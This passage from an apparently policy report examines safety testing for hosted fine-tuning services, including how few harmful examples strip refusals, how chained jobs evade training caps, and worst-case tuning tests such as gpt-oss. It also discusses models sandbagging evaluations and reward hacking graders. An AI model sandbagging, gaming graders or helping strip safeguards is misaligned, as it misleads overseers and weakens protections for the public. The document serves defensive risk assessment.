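Sawers collected similar views from people in the industry. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, said a few firms, such as the programming-tool maker Cursor, train models more than ever with their own specialists and computing clusters, while everyone else improves the software around the model. Both work in businesses that could gain from a shift away from fine-tuning, and neither offered figures.

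In August, OpenAI's own guide still gave good reasons to tune, such as teaching a smaller, faster model one task when a larger model would cost too much, and training on more examples than fit in a prompt. The email also doesn't establish why OpenAI had added no self-service model newer than April 2025. Safety may have played a part, since OpenAI knew by then how easily tuning removes refusals, but there is no public evidence for it.

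### Whether to withhold tuning from the strongest models

Whatever OpenAI's motive, customers can't tune its strongest models on the self-service platform. There's a good safety case for that. Refusals are one of several layers of protection around a capable model, and a customer can remove them through a hosted fine-tuning service for a couple of dollars. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach as defence in depth, which combines model training with blocking safeguards and monitoring. A provider that uses several layers in case one fails has little reason to sell customers a way to remove one.

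The danger also grows with the model's ability. GPT-4.1 without refusals will help with many harmful projects, but its abilities limit how much it can contribute. Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If someone removed its refusals by fine-tuning, only the safeguards outside the weights would remain, and they would have to work almost every time.

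One could object that OpenAI already lets some customers do dangerous things with strong models. It gives GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security professionals so that they can write exploits, which an ordinary customer's model should refuse to do. OpenAI could vet fine-tuning customers in the same way and open its best models to those who pass. A hospital or bank with a well-defined task would be better served by this than by a ban. Vetting also fits the framework, in which trusted access is one of the claims that can support a release.

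But vetting customers protects much better against malice than against accidents. A reputable software company could cause emergent misalignment by training a model on its own flawed code. In a chatbot, that mostly produces alarming text, but a misaligned model that can attack computer systems on its own could do real damage before anyone noticed. Researchers haven't published tests of emergent misalignment in closed models this capable, so OpenAI would have to run those tests itself before letting even a trusted customer tune one.

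Customers do lose something without fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a forum user said that a tuned GPT-4.1 was the only way to give a fictional character a consistent personality, after a prompt and retrieval (looking up relevant text for each request) had not been enough. Businesses have made larger gains. In 2024 Cosine, a start-up, used a tuned GPT-4o to score 43.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs, the highest score at the time. Distyl, which builds AI systems for large companies, also used a tuned GPT-4o to come first on a test of writing database queries. Newer models can probably do many such tasks well without tuning, as OpenAI would argue, but a forum post and two success stories from 2024 are too little evidence to tell how many.

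Some of these customers will move to open-weight models, where LoRA and similar methods remain available, as Sawers notes, but they will lose the provider's checks. That reduces safety for an ordinary firm whose training might weaken refusals by accident, since it may have no staff who would think to test for this. Other customers will write longer prompts for a newer closed model, which leaves the provider's refusal training in place. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers choose each route, so the net effect is unknown.

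Withholding fine-tuning also does little to stop a determined attacker in any dangerous skill where open models have caught up. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the other developer. The same conditions would suit a decision to reopen fine-tuning.

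On the present evidence, providers are right to withhold tuning from models they rate High or Critical, at least until they have shown that their other safeguards work even when the model doesn't refuse. The case for withholding it from small or older models is much weaker. OpenAI said in 2025 that models of GPT-4.1's generation were too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, and a customer who tunes an open model instead faces fewer checks. OpenAI's closure ends tuning for exactly those small and older models, which makes more sense as a business decision than as a safety measure.

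## Setting bounds on the modifications a service allows

Before a provider can judge whether a fine-tuning service is safe, it has to work out which tuned models customers could produce with it. The permitted range is all the modifications that the service's rules and limits allow. It includes modifications no customer has made yet, but excludes some that customers could make only if they had their own copy of the weights.

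### Listing what the customer controls

An assessor, who may work for the provider or an outside body, can describe most of the range of modifications a service allows by listing everything the provider's documentation says the customer controls, with the limit on each. The table does this for the closed OpenAI models on Microsoft's service, using Microsoft's list of quotas, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, as they stood between March and June 2026. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, divide their use of a service into "resources", and one customer can have many.

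| What the customer controls | Microsoft's limit |
|---|---|
| Base model | Six OpenAI models, plus GPT-5 by invitation |
| Training method | Set by the model: supervised for GPT-4o mini; supervised or preference for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models; reinforcement for o4-mini and GPT-5 |
| Training data | At least 10 examples, in a file under 512 MB (roughly 130 million tokens) |
| Passes through the data | No separate maximum, but tokens × passes can't exceed 2 billion a job |
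| Batch size | Up to 256 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | No maximum; 0.02 to 0.2 recommended |
| Custom grader | One, which may combine several; code can't exceed 256 KB, run longer than two minutes or use a network |
| Length of a job | 720 hours; reinforcement jobs also pause at $5,000 |
| Tuning a tuned model again | Allowed, with up to 100 jobs per resource |
| System prompt at use | Free choice; Microsoft advises keeping the one used in training |
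| Tools at use | Up to 128 per request |

Several of these entries are not hard limits. The figures for the learning rate and the system prompt are advice, and a customer whose reinforcement job pauses at $5,000 can resume it with no further limit on cost. Other entries have to be read together, because the 2-billion cap allows about 15 passes over the largest possible file but could allow thousands over a small one.

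Other providers set different limits. Google accepts up to 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash but limits the file to 1 GB. A file with the maximum number of examples would have room for only about 100 characters in each, so most customers would reach the size limit first. Google offers five adapter sizes, from 1 to 16. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accepts between 32 and 10,000 examples for Claude 3 Haiku, each under 32,000 tokens, so one pass over the data covers at most 320 million tokens.

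A published limit may be only the default. AWS's *Model requirements for training and validation datasets* lists one cap of 10,000 records that is adjustable through the company's quota system. An assessor should therefore write down the highest value the provider would grant, including to its largest customers.

Customers can also choose among the models that tuning produces. Microsoft lets them set the random seed and keeps the three most recent versions of the model from each job, so a customer can tune on the same file many times and keep whichever version suits them. Fraser and colleagues found that tuned models vary from run to run, so the range of modifications a service allows includes the worst result of many attempts.

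### Why nobody can test every point

OpenAI allows 1 to 50 passes over the training file and batches of 1 to 256 examples, or 12,800 combinations. At the $50 that FAR.AI's researchers paid for an average job, running them all would cost $640,000 for a single file at a single learning rate. There are far more possible files. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, ten examples of 200 tokens each can be written in 100,000²⁰⁰⁰ ways, a one followed by ten thousand zeros. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try.

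A handful of typical jobs is a poor substitute, because the outcome depends heavily on the settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of methods meant to make open models resist harmful tuning. The developers of these methods often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other researchers attacked the same kind of defence, the best held for only several hundred. An assessor who tries one convenient configuration can easily overestimate a model's resistance in the same way.

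### Corner testing

One way around this is to test only the extremes. The assessor tunes the model on harmful files with each combination of the highest and lowest number of passes, batch size and learning rate, for a total of 2³ = 8. Preference tuning adds the beta setting, which doubles the total to 16.

Corner testing takes little compute, but it assumes that harm rises or falls steadily as each setting changes, so that the worst case lies at an extreme. The evidence doesn't support that assumption. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over harmless data didn't reliably increase harm. Extreme settings can also badly damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that produced the most harmful-looking answers, full retraining cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam, from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to every request but be of little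 use to anyone. Some controls also have no extreme to test, since neither Microsoft nor OpenAI caps the learning-rate multiplier and the content of a training file has no maximum.

An automated search inside the range handles this better. Hossain and colleagues ran up to 40 trials for each pairing of 21 open models with nine methods of weakening safety. From each pairing, they kept the most harmful modified model that had lost no more than a tenth of its exam score. Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 on the StrongREJECT test after at least one method. At FAR.AI's average price, 40 trials of nine methods would cost about $18,000 per base model, a trivial amount for a large provider. Some of the nine methods need direct access to the weights or to the model's internal activity, so they wouldn't be possible through a hosted service anyway.

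Relying on a search still means assuming that 40 trials come close to the worst case, and a patient customer with a better idea for the training file may find something worse. Most of the models tested had 8 billion weights or fewer. Smaller searches on models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar scores, but nobody has published a comparable search on a closed model.

### Testing a version at least as altered

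The assessor can also skip the search and build a version of the model that is at least as altered as anything a customer could make. The argument is that if this version is acceptably safe behind the provider's filters and account controls, every customer's version must be too.

Whether this works depends on what "altered" means. As a simplification, suppose the danger from misuse is the product of how willing the model is to help and how able it is:

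danger = willingness × ability

A model's willingness to comply is highest when it never refuses. A helpful-only model, an internal version with little or no refusal training, is close to that limit, so testing it accounts for any training file, setting or seed that might weaken refusals. This is the strongest form of the argument because the assessor doesn't need to know how a customer would weaken refusals.

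Unlike willingness, ability has no ceiling, and heavy training can lower it. In an invented example where danger is willingness times ability, one tuned model never refuses, but heavy training has cut its ability to 0.2, so its danger is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Another refuses one request in ten and has kept an ability of 0.6, so its danger is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The first model is more altered but less dangerous, so an assessor who tested it would learn nothing useful about the second. The tested version has to be at least as willing and at least as able as any customer's, and the amount of training is a bad guide to either.

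The argument doesn't cover broad misbehaviour. A helpful-only model will answer a harmful request, but it doesn't volunteer harmful advice to a bored user, whereas GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. No known version of a model is as misaligned as possible in every setting, and Dubiński and colleagues' tuned models misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled their training data. The provider therefore has to test each tuned model for this kind of damage in a setting similar to the customer's.

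### Narrowing the service until testing covers it

A provider can also limit customers' choices to a set small enough to test. Google offers five adapter sizes, few enough to try one by one. For its own Nova models, AWS lets customers set three training parameters, each with a published minimum and maximum. A provider could go further and fix the number of training passes and the learning rate, so that customers can't change them.

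This assumes that the provider has removed the choices that matter. It mostly hasn't done so for refusals, because a service with no adjustable settings would still accept a file of ten harmful examples. To protect refusals by narrowing the service, the provider would have to restrict what the tuned model can be used for. For instance, it could offer tuning only for sorting text into a fixed list of labels and enforce that list outside the model's weights. A model that can return only "fraud" or "not fraud" can't explain how to make a weapon, whatever its training data contained. A bank might accept this restriction, but a company that wants a model to write in its house style couldn't use the service.

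Allowing a narrow range of modifications to strong models and a wide range to weak ones seems most sensible, since the weak models need less protection.

### Refusals and new ability need separate bounds

No ordinary cap will stop a customer from removing refusals. Ten examples were enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ten is also the minimum that Microsoft and OpenAI accept. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples aren't enough to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may be true of the customer's task but is wrong about refusals. Much tighter limits don't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and it still brought Qwen3-8B to 0.56 on StrongREJECT before they adjusted a defence to resist it. OpenAI's example job uses 100 updates, which would exceed that step limit. An assessor should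 assume that the permitted range includes a version without refusals.

New ability is different, at least in theory. A model can't learn organic chemistry from ten examples, so a cap on data might keep customers from making it much more capable. The public evidence for this is thin. In its guide, Microsoft says that doubling the dataset can lead to a linear increase in quality. Taken literally, each doubling adds the same gain *g*, so the quality *Q* from *n* examples is

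Q(n) = Q(n₀) + g × log₂(n / n₀)

where n₀ is the starting number. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds about 3.3*g*, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. On this rule a cap does limit ability, but only gently. A provider that cuts its cap to a tenth takes away a little over three doublings, and the customer keeps everything gained before that.

Microsoft gives no figures for the rule, which concerns quality on the customer's own task. The rule can't hold forever because scores can't keep rising, and Microsoft also warns that poor examples can make a model worse. No published study seems to measure how a dangerous skill grows with the amount of fine-tuning data on a hosted service.

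OpenAI reports improvements from fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, probably because the model could already do the task and only needed to learn what the customer wanted. OpenAI also describes how customers can train a smaller model on a larger model's answers until it performs similarly on one specific task. A cap on data may do little to prevent this. But the customer needs a stronger model to copy from, so this is a smaller worry for the best models than for cheaper ones.

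Caps on training data are most useful for limiting how much broad knowledge a customer can add to a model. OpenAI added 10 billion tokens' worth of legal text for Harvey, about 77 times what fits into the largest file Microsoft accepts and 31 times the most that AWS accepts for Claude 3 Haiku. This is one commercial project, and nobody has published how much worse the result would have been with a tenth of the data, but it suggests that a customer couldn't turn a general model into a deep specialist in a single fine-tuning job.

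To test whether its cap on training data limits how skilled customers can make its model in a risky subject, a provider could tune the model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the permitted data and measure its skill each time. If skill is still rising at the cap, the cap is limiting it, and raising the cap will make the tuned models more capable. If skill levels off well before the cap, the cap makes no difference and the provider needs another safeguard.

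### How chained jobs defeat a cap

All of this assumes a single fine-tuning job, but customers can fine-tune a tuned model again. Suppose a service caps the training file at 50 million tokens and the number of passes at three. One job can then use up to 150 million token-passes, where a token-pass is one token processed once in training.

50 million × 3 = 150 million token-passes per job

The cap per job bounds very little by itself, because a customer can run ten jobs in succession, each starting from the model the last one produced, and reach 1.5 billion. If the assessor tested the model only up to 150 million, that is ten times the amount tested. Under Microsoft's doubling rule, ten jobs with fresh data would add about 3.3 doublings, so the model wouldn't become ten times as capable.

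Microsoft's actual limits are much looser than the hypothetical ones. It allows 100 jobs of 2 billion token-passes each, or 200 billion per resource. It also allows 30 resources per region in each subscription, for a total of 6 trillion. That is slightly more than the 5.6 trillion tokens needed to reach the European Commission's one-third threshold on an assumed model with 100 billion active parameters.

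In practice, cost and time are the tighter limits. At the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged to train GPT-4o in 2024, those 6 trillion tokens would cost $150 million. Chained jobs also have to run one after another, so 3,000 jobs at a day each would take more than eight years. A project of Harvey's size would still be feasible. Training on ten billion tokens in a single pass would take 77 jobs, which is within Microsoft's limit for one resource, and would cost about $250,000.

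The remedy is to count training along the model's whole ancestry:

(tokens × passes in job 1) + (tokens × passes in job 2) + … ≤ cap

With a total of 150 million, the hypothetical customer could still run ten jobs of 15 million each, which leaves plenty of room to correct mistakes and add examples. Counting per account would work less well, because Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a model between resources and subscriptions. Counting by ancestry looks feasible, since Microsoft includes the base model and a job number in every tuned model's name. A customer could get around this count by training a fresh model on the old one's answers, but the limits on a single job would then apply again.

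Using a small adapter doesn't reliably limit the total change from a chain of fine-tuning jobs either. If the service adds a new adapter with each job, ten adapters of rank 16 can together make a change of rank up to 160. Providers generally don't publish whether they add a new adapter or continue training the existing one.

Providers should also compare each tuned model with the original base model. If they compare it only with its immediate parent, a long series of small changes could pass every check. Alternatively, they could forbid repeated tuning, which Microsoft already doesn't support for the open models on its service.

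### Reinforcement tuning is harder to bound

In supervised tuning, the assessor can read the examples and see roughly what the model will learn. In reinforcement tuning, the model writes much of the training text during the job, so the assessor can't read it beforehand. In a real job whose log OpenAI publishes, one training step produced about 500 answers containing 1.67 million tokens of reasoning. If all 20 steps were alike, the model wrote more than 33 million tokens. OpenAI's limit of 50,000 training examples applies only to the prompts, not to the text the model writes.

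It would be better to cap the amount of computing, but the published limits are vague. In July 2025, Microsoft let customers multiply the computing spent on exploring possible answers by a factor of 0.5 to 3. Its 2026 guide lists the same setting but gives no range.

The grader is the hardest part to describe. A text comparison is easy to inspect, and a 256 KB program can be inspected with more effort. Microsoft is also previewing graders that run on a remote server and return a score. If the customer runs that server, the provider can't see how it calculates the score, and the customer could change the rule halfway through the job. A provider that wants to know the range of modifications it permits should probably not offer such graders for a model with dangerous abilities.

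A model can learn to reward hack even when its grader was written in good faith. To detect this, Microsoft suggests checking whether training and validation scores diverge, but a flawed grader can reward the same trick on both sets, and then the scores will agree.

Reinforcement tuning is limited by its need for a model that already succeeds occasionally. Microsoft's list of models adds another limit, perhaps by accident. No model on it accepts both supervised and reinforcement tuning, so a customer can't teach a model the basics from examples and then improve the skill with a grader. Neither limit is foolproof. A customer could start with easier versions of a task, at which the model sometimes succeeds, and work up to harder ones. Reinforcement tuning could also make a dangerous skill reliable if the model already shows it once in fifty attempts. The assessor has to measure the finished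 model, because the customer's inputs don't show how far the skill has improved.

### When to redraw the bounds

A new base model affects every item in the list, because removing its refusals exposes whatever it can do. Results for an older model therefore don't carry over, even if every limit stays the same. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives instructions for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models whose limits appear above. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the newer Nova 2 Lite beside Claude 3 Haiku.

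A new fine-tuning method requires the same work. Microsoft lets invited customers use reinforcement tuning on GPT-5, and nobody has published a safety test of that combination. Limiting access to invited customers makes it easier to know who they are, but it doesn't change which modifications they can make.

When a provider raises a limit, an assessor has to judge whether the change calls for new tests. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Microsoft raised its limit on simultaneous jobs per resource from one to three, or five on its cheapest tier. It also doubled the number of tuned models a customer can deploy to ten and the number of training files to 100. These changes don't allow a longer chain of successive jobs, because those jobs can't run at the same time, and the cap of 2 billion tokens per job stayed the same. But customers can now try more variations in the same time, so an assessor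 who assumed one attempt at a time should revisit that assumption. A higher cap on tokens per job, or on total jobs per resource, would call for new tests.

The bounds also apply only to one service, even if another service offers the same model. Microsoft plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running on its service until 31 March 2027. OpenAI's limit of 50 passes never applied there, so an assessment of GPT-4o on OpenAI's platform doesn't cover versions that customers tune on Microsoft's.

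## Testing the base model in the forms customers could give it

Once a provider knows which tuned models its service would allow, it can build the most worrying ones itself and test them before any customer gets access. The provider first chooses the harms to look for and the versions of the model to test, then obtains or trains those versions and tests them. Finally, it compares the results with what people could do without the service and decides whether to open the service to customers.

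### From a list of harms to a decision

Testers need to choose an attacker as well as a harm. A novice trying to make a known biological weapon needs basic explanations, while an experienced team needs help with problems that textbooks don't cover, so the same model could be dangerous in one case and useless in the other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes detailed profiles of attackers as an underexplored part of misuse testing. For a fine-tuning service, the profiles should also include customers who damage the model by accident.

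The provider then needs several versions of the model, because no single one covers every risk:

| Version | How the provider gets it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Released base model | It already exists | What people can do without the service |
| Helpful-only model | An internal snapshot, or extra training that rewards compliance | What the model can do once refusals are gone |
| Harm-tuned model | A worst-case tuning test in each dangerous subject | How much skill a customer could add |
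| Ordinary tuned models | Typical customer jobs, each run several times | How much damage harmless data does |

These versions need two kinds of test because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. Conduct tests look at how a model behaves towards ordinary users and matter most for the ordinary tuned models. Capability tests measure what a model could help someone achieve. The three main kinds are automated tests, red-teaming by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

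Uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm. Anthropic ran one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven leading companies to have run such a trial.

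Trials with human participants are also expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 527 people without specialist training wrote attack plans and 67 experts assessed them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) No provider will run a trial like that for every version of a model. It makes sense to run it on the helpful-only model and use automated tests for the rest.

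The provider should set its thresholds before it sees the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "rule-in" and "rule-out" thresholds among Anthropic's methods, along with human and model baselines. A score below the rule-out threshold is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and a score above the rule-in threshold is evidence that it has one. Scores between the two call for harder tests.

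### What a helpful-only model can stand in for

A helpful-only model shouldn't refuse anything, and on uncontroversial subjects it should be at least about as capable as the released model. Developers don't always have one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains that a company may train its model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists and the company has to build one for testing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company made several helpful-only snapshots while it was training the model.

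A good helpful-only model can stand in for every customer job whose only effect is to remove refusals, however the customer did it.

It can't substitute for a model that has gained new skill from specialist data or a well-designed grader, and it doesn't show the kind of broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on insecure code caused in GPT-4o.

A helpful-only model might also do worse on a test than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including some from a helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* accepts this assumption for now but doubts it will stay true, and expects it to fail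 exactly when the stakes are high.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published test of a model tuned for harm used an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

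In a separate step, they used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which brought refusals close to 0% while the model kept its score on a hard science exam. To add skill, they then trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking challenges with a computer terminal.

In biology, the tuned model improved a lot on some tests. On one that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the team had trained it specifically for that. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one in-house test and did worse than o3 on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests,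 on which the tuned model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1.

The training improved the model's hacking very little. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The small gain on that set was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require a longer chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Training on successful examples from a stronger model didn't help, and letting the model choose among several attempts at each step added no more than four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

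The researchers attribute most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and to the browser. Neither could help with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests and rarely chose to browse during them. Most hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. On this evidence, a helpful-only gpt-oss with a browser would have been a reasonable substitute for the fully tuned model. But gpt-oss had received extensive reinforcement learning before release, which left less room for improvement. Older models may have more, as Cosine's success in tuning GPT-4o to fix software bugs suggests.

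OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the tuned model didn't reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests.

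The study has limits, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training datasets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They didn't tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI was also judging its own release, although SecureBio took part.

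### Tests since gpt-oss

A year later, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only leading open model with published results from adversarial tuning tests run before its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such tests should be necessary before any open release, because the developer has to reason about many possible altered versions of the model.

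An assessment can rely too heavily on comparison with other models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the company's first open model "Limited" in four areas of severe risk, meaning that Beam causes no material shift compared with similar open models. Beam scored 48.5% on one molecular biology test, and all 12 open models compared with it also scored well above 33%, which already exceeds the median expert's score. Beam can therefore be ordinary for an open model and still outscore most experts on that test, though Reflection AI cautions that the test covers knowledge and not laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High or Critical without any single release looking like a big step.

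Amazon's assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite is more directly relevant, because AWS lets customers tune that model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports an independent uplift study with nearly 800 participants, which placed the model below Amazon's overall threshold but found meaningful uplift in the radiological part. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. This was the right kind of fix for a model that customers can alter, because tuning doesn't change those safeguards, provided Amazon also applies them to tuned versions. The company behind the 527-person study also updated its content moderation, but part of its fix was in the model's training, which a customer's tuning could undo. That study recommends retesting before any "capability expansion" where it finds material uplift, and opening a fine-tuning service should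 count as one.

### Whether the method carries over to closed models

The method is technically easy to apply to closed models, because the provider already has the weights. Wallace and colleagues did part of this when they removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model, and compared it with gpt-oss. They wanted to see whether gpt-oss knew less biology because OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in its pre-training. The two models performed about equally, so the cut had made little difference. o4-mini was also the model OpenAI offered customers for reinforcement fine-tuning. But no company seems to have published a test in which it trained a closed, tunable model for a dangerous skill.

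Before the gpt-oss study appeared, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence that it had. The gpt-oss study is good evidence that OpenAI did so for an open release. The case for running such tests on a hosted service is nearly as strong, though the method would need a few changes.

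Tests designed for open-weight models give the tester more power than a customer of a hosted service has. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal techniques and could train the model while it browsed the web, whereas a customer can use only the methods and settings the provider offers. If a model stays below the danger level after that training, a customer probably can't get it there through the service. If the model does reach the danger level, the result is harder to interpret, and the provider might repeat the test within its own service's limits before deciding not to sell fine-tuning for that model.

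The baseline also has to change. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 as a rough upper limit on what attackers could already get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting harmful requests into innocent-looking ones. A provider deciding whether to let customers fine-tune o3 couldn't use that baseline, because fine-tuning would give customers a helpful-only o3. The provider would have to compare the tuned model with the released one under the best known jailbreaks, and with the best open model, also fine-tuned.

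One advantage of a hosted service is that the provider can close it again. The provider could open tuning to a few customers, watch what they do and retest before admitting more. Casper and colleagues describe tuning through an API as a possible stage before an open release. They say the developer would typically leave the training data unrestricted at that stage to see realistic misuse. A provider that intends to keep its model closed does not have that reason to accept harmful data.

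Even a well-run test shows only the worst result the testers managed to produce. In a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats the abilities that any one-time test brings out as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and says that established methods cannot confidently estimate a model's worst-case risk.

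### Tamper benchmarks

A tamper benchmark runs the same attacks on many models so their results can be compared. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, varies the model, the method of weakening it and the training settings. Besides scoring harmful answers, it gives each altered model 560 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam to check whether the attack has badly damaged its general abilities. This check works fairly well. When a model's exam score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

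Jailbreak-tuning did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84 out of 1. The other ways of training on harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so choosing a weaker method made little difference to an attacker. Extra safety training didn't protect models consistently. The post-trained Qwen3 models resisted somewhat better than the base versions, but the post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers.

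Hossain and colleagues also tested methods meant to harden a model against tuning. Most made almost no difference, and some damaged the model badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious methods with and without CRL, one of the hardening methods.

TamperBench's method is more useful to a provider of closed models than its results. It tests open, mostly small models and measures whether their refusals survive tampering, which nobody should expect of a hosted model anyway. None of its nine methods uses preference or reinforcement fine-tuning, the two methods for which public evidence on closed models is thinnest. A provider could copy the search over settings and the limit on lost ability, add those two methods, and replace StrongREJECT with tests of the dangerous skill it is worried about.

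### Errors that make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is

The most common mistake is to tune the model too weakly. Hossain and colleagues found that one hardening method, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weakened attack, but the full-strength attack brought every hardened model in that experiment to at least 0.82. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own defence, which slowed harmful tuning but failed at a higher learning rate or after 20 passes through the data. The tuning was probably too weak if harm was still rising when the test stopped, or if the worst result came from the most aggressive setting tried. Assessors can correct this by widening the range of settings until more training no longer increases harm.

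Results that show little improvement also need to be checked. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, which could have meant that the training was weak or that the model was near its limit. The team tried several other methods and read the failures before concluding that the model was probably near its limit.

Another mistake is to treat a model's willingness to answer as a measure of its usefulness, since heavy tuning can ruin a model that agrees to everything. The same mistake can make a defence look better than it is. A version of Llama-3-8B hardened with a method called TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version, but its exam score had fallen from about 45% to 18%, and 22% of its answers didn't give the letter the question asked for. Readers should look for a high harm score alongside a collapsed exam score, or a low harm score from a model that has become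 bad at everything.

Refusals can also hide skill. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats that its tuned version answered better than experts. Suppose that a model can answer 60% of the questions on a biology test but refuses a quarter of them. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores

0.75 × 0.60 = 45%

and the assessor underestimates it by 15 points. On one advanced biology test, Reflection AI reports Beam's accuracy with refusals excluded as well as included, which avoids the problem. On three others it counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

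The last common error is to fine-tune the model only once, although results vary from run to run. If one run in five produces a dangerous model, an assessor who trains one model will miss the danger 80% of the time, while one who trains ten will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Testing the same tuned model repeatedly doesn't solve this. Reflection AI ran each automated biology test three times on every model, which measures how much a finished model's answers vary but not how much another training run would change them. An error bar based only on repeated answers or resampled questions is a sign of this mistake.

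### Two ways to justify opening the service

A provider can argue that its model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed (the incapacity argument), or that the safeguards fine-tuning can't alter would prevent such harm (the safeguards argument).

The incapacity argument is the better one where it is true, because it doesn't require the provider to catch anybody. In simplified form, it needs

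c + g + e < T

where c is the helpful-only model's score on a dangerous skill, g is the most a customer's training could add, e is an allowance for what the tests missed, and T is the level at which severe harm becomes possible. Suppose T is 70, g is 5 and e is 10. A model scoring 40 passes with 15 points to spare. A model scoring 56 fails, although it is still 14 points short of the danger level. The argument therefore stops working before a model becomes dangerous, and it stops earlier if the provider has tested badly, because e has to be larger.

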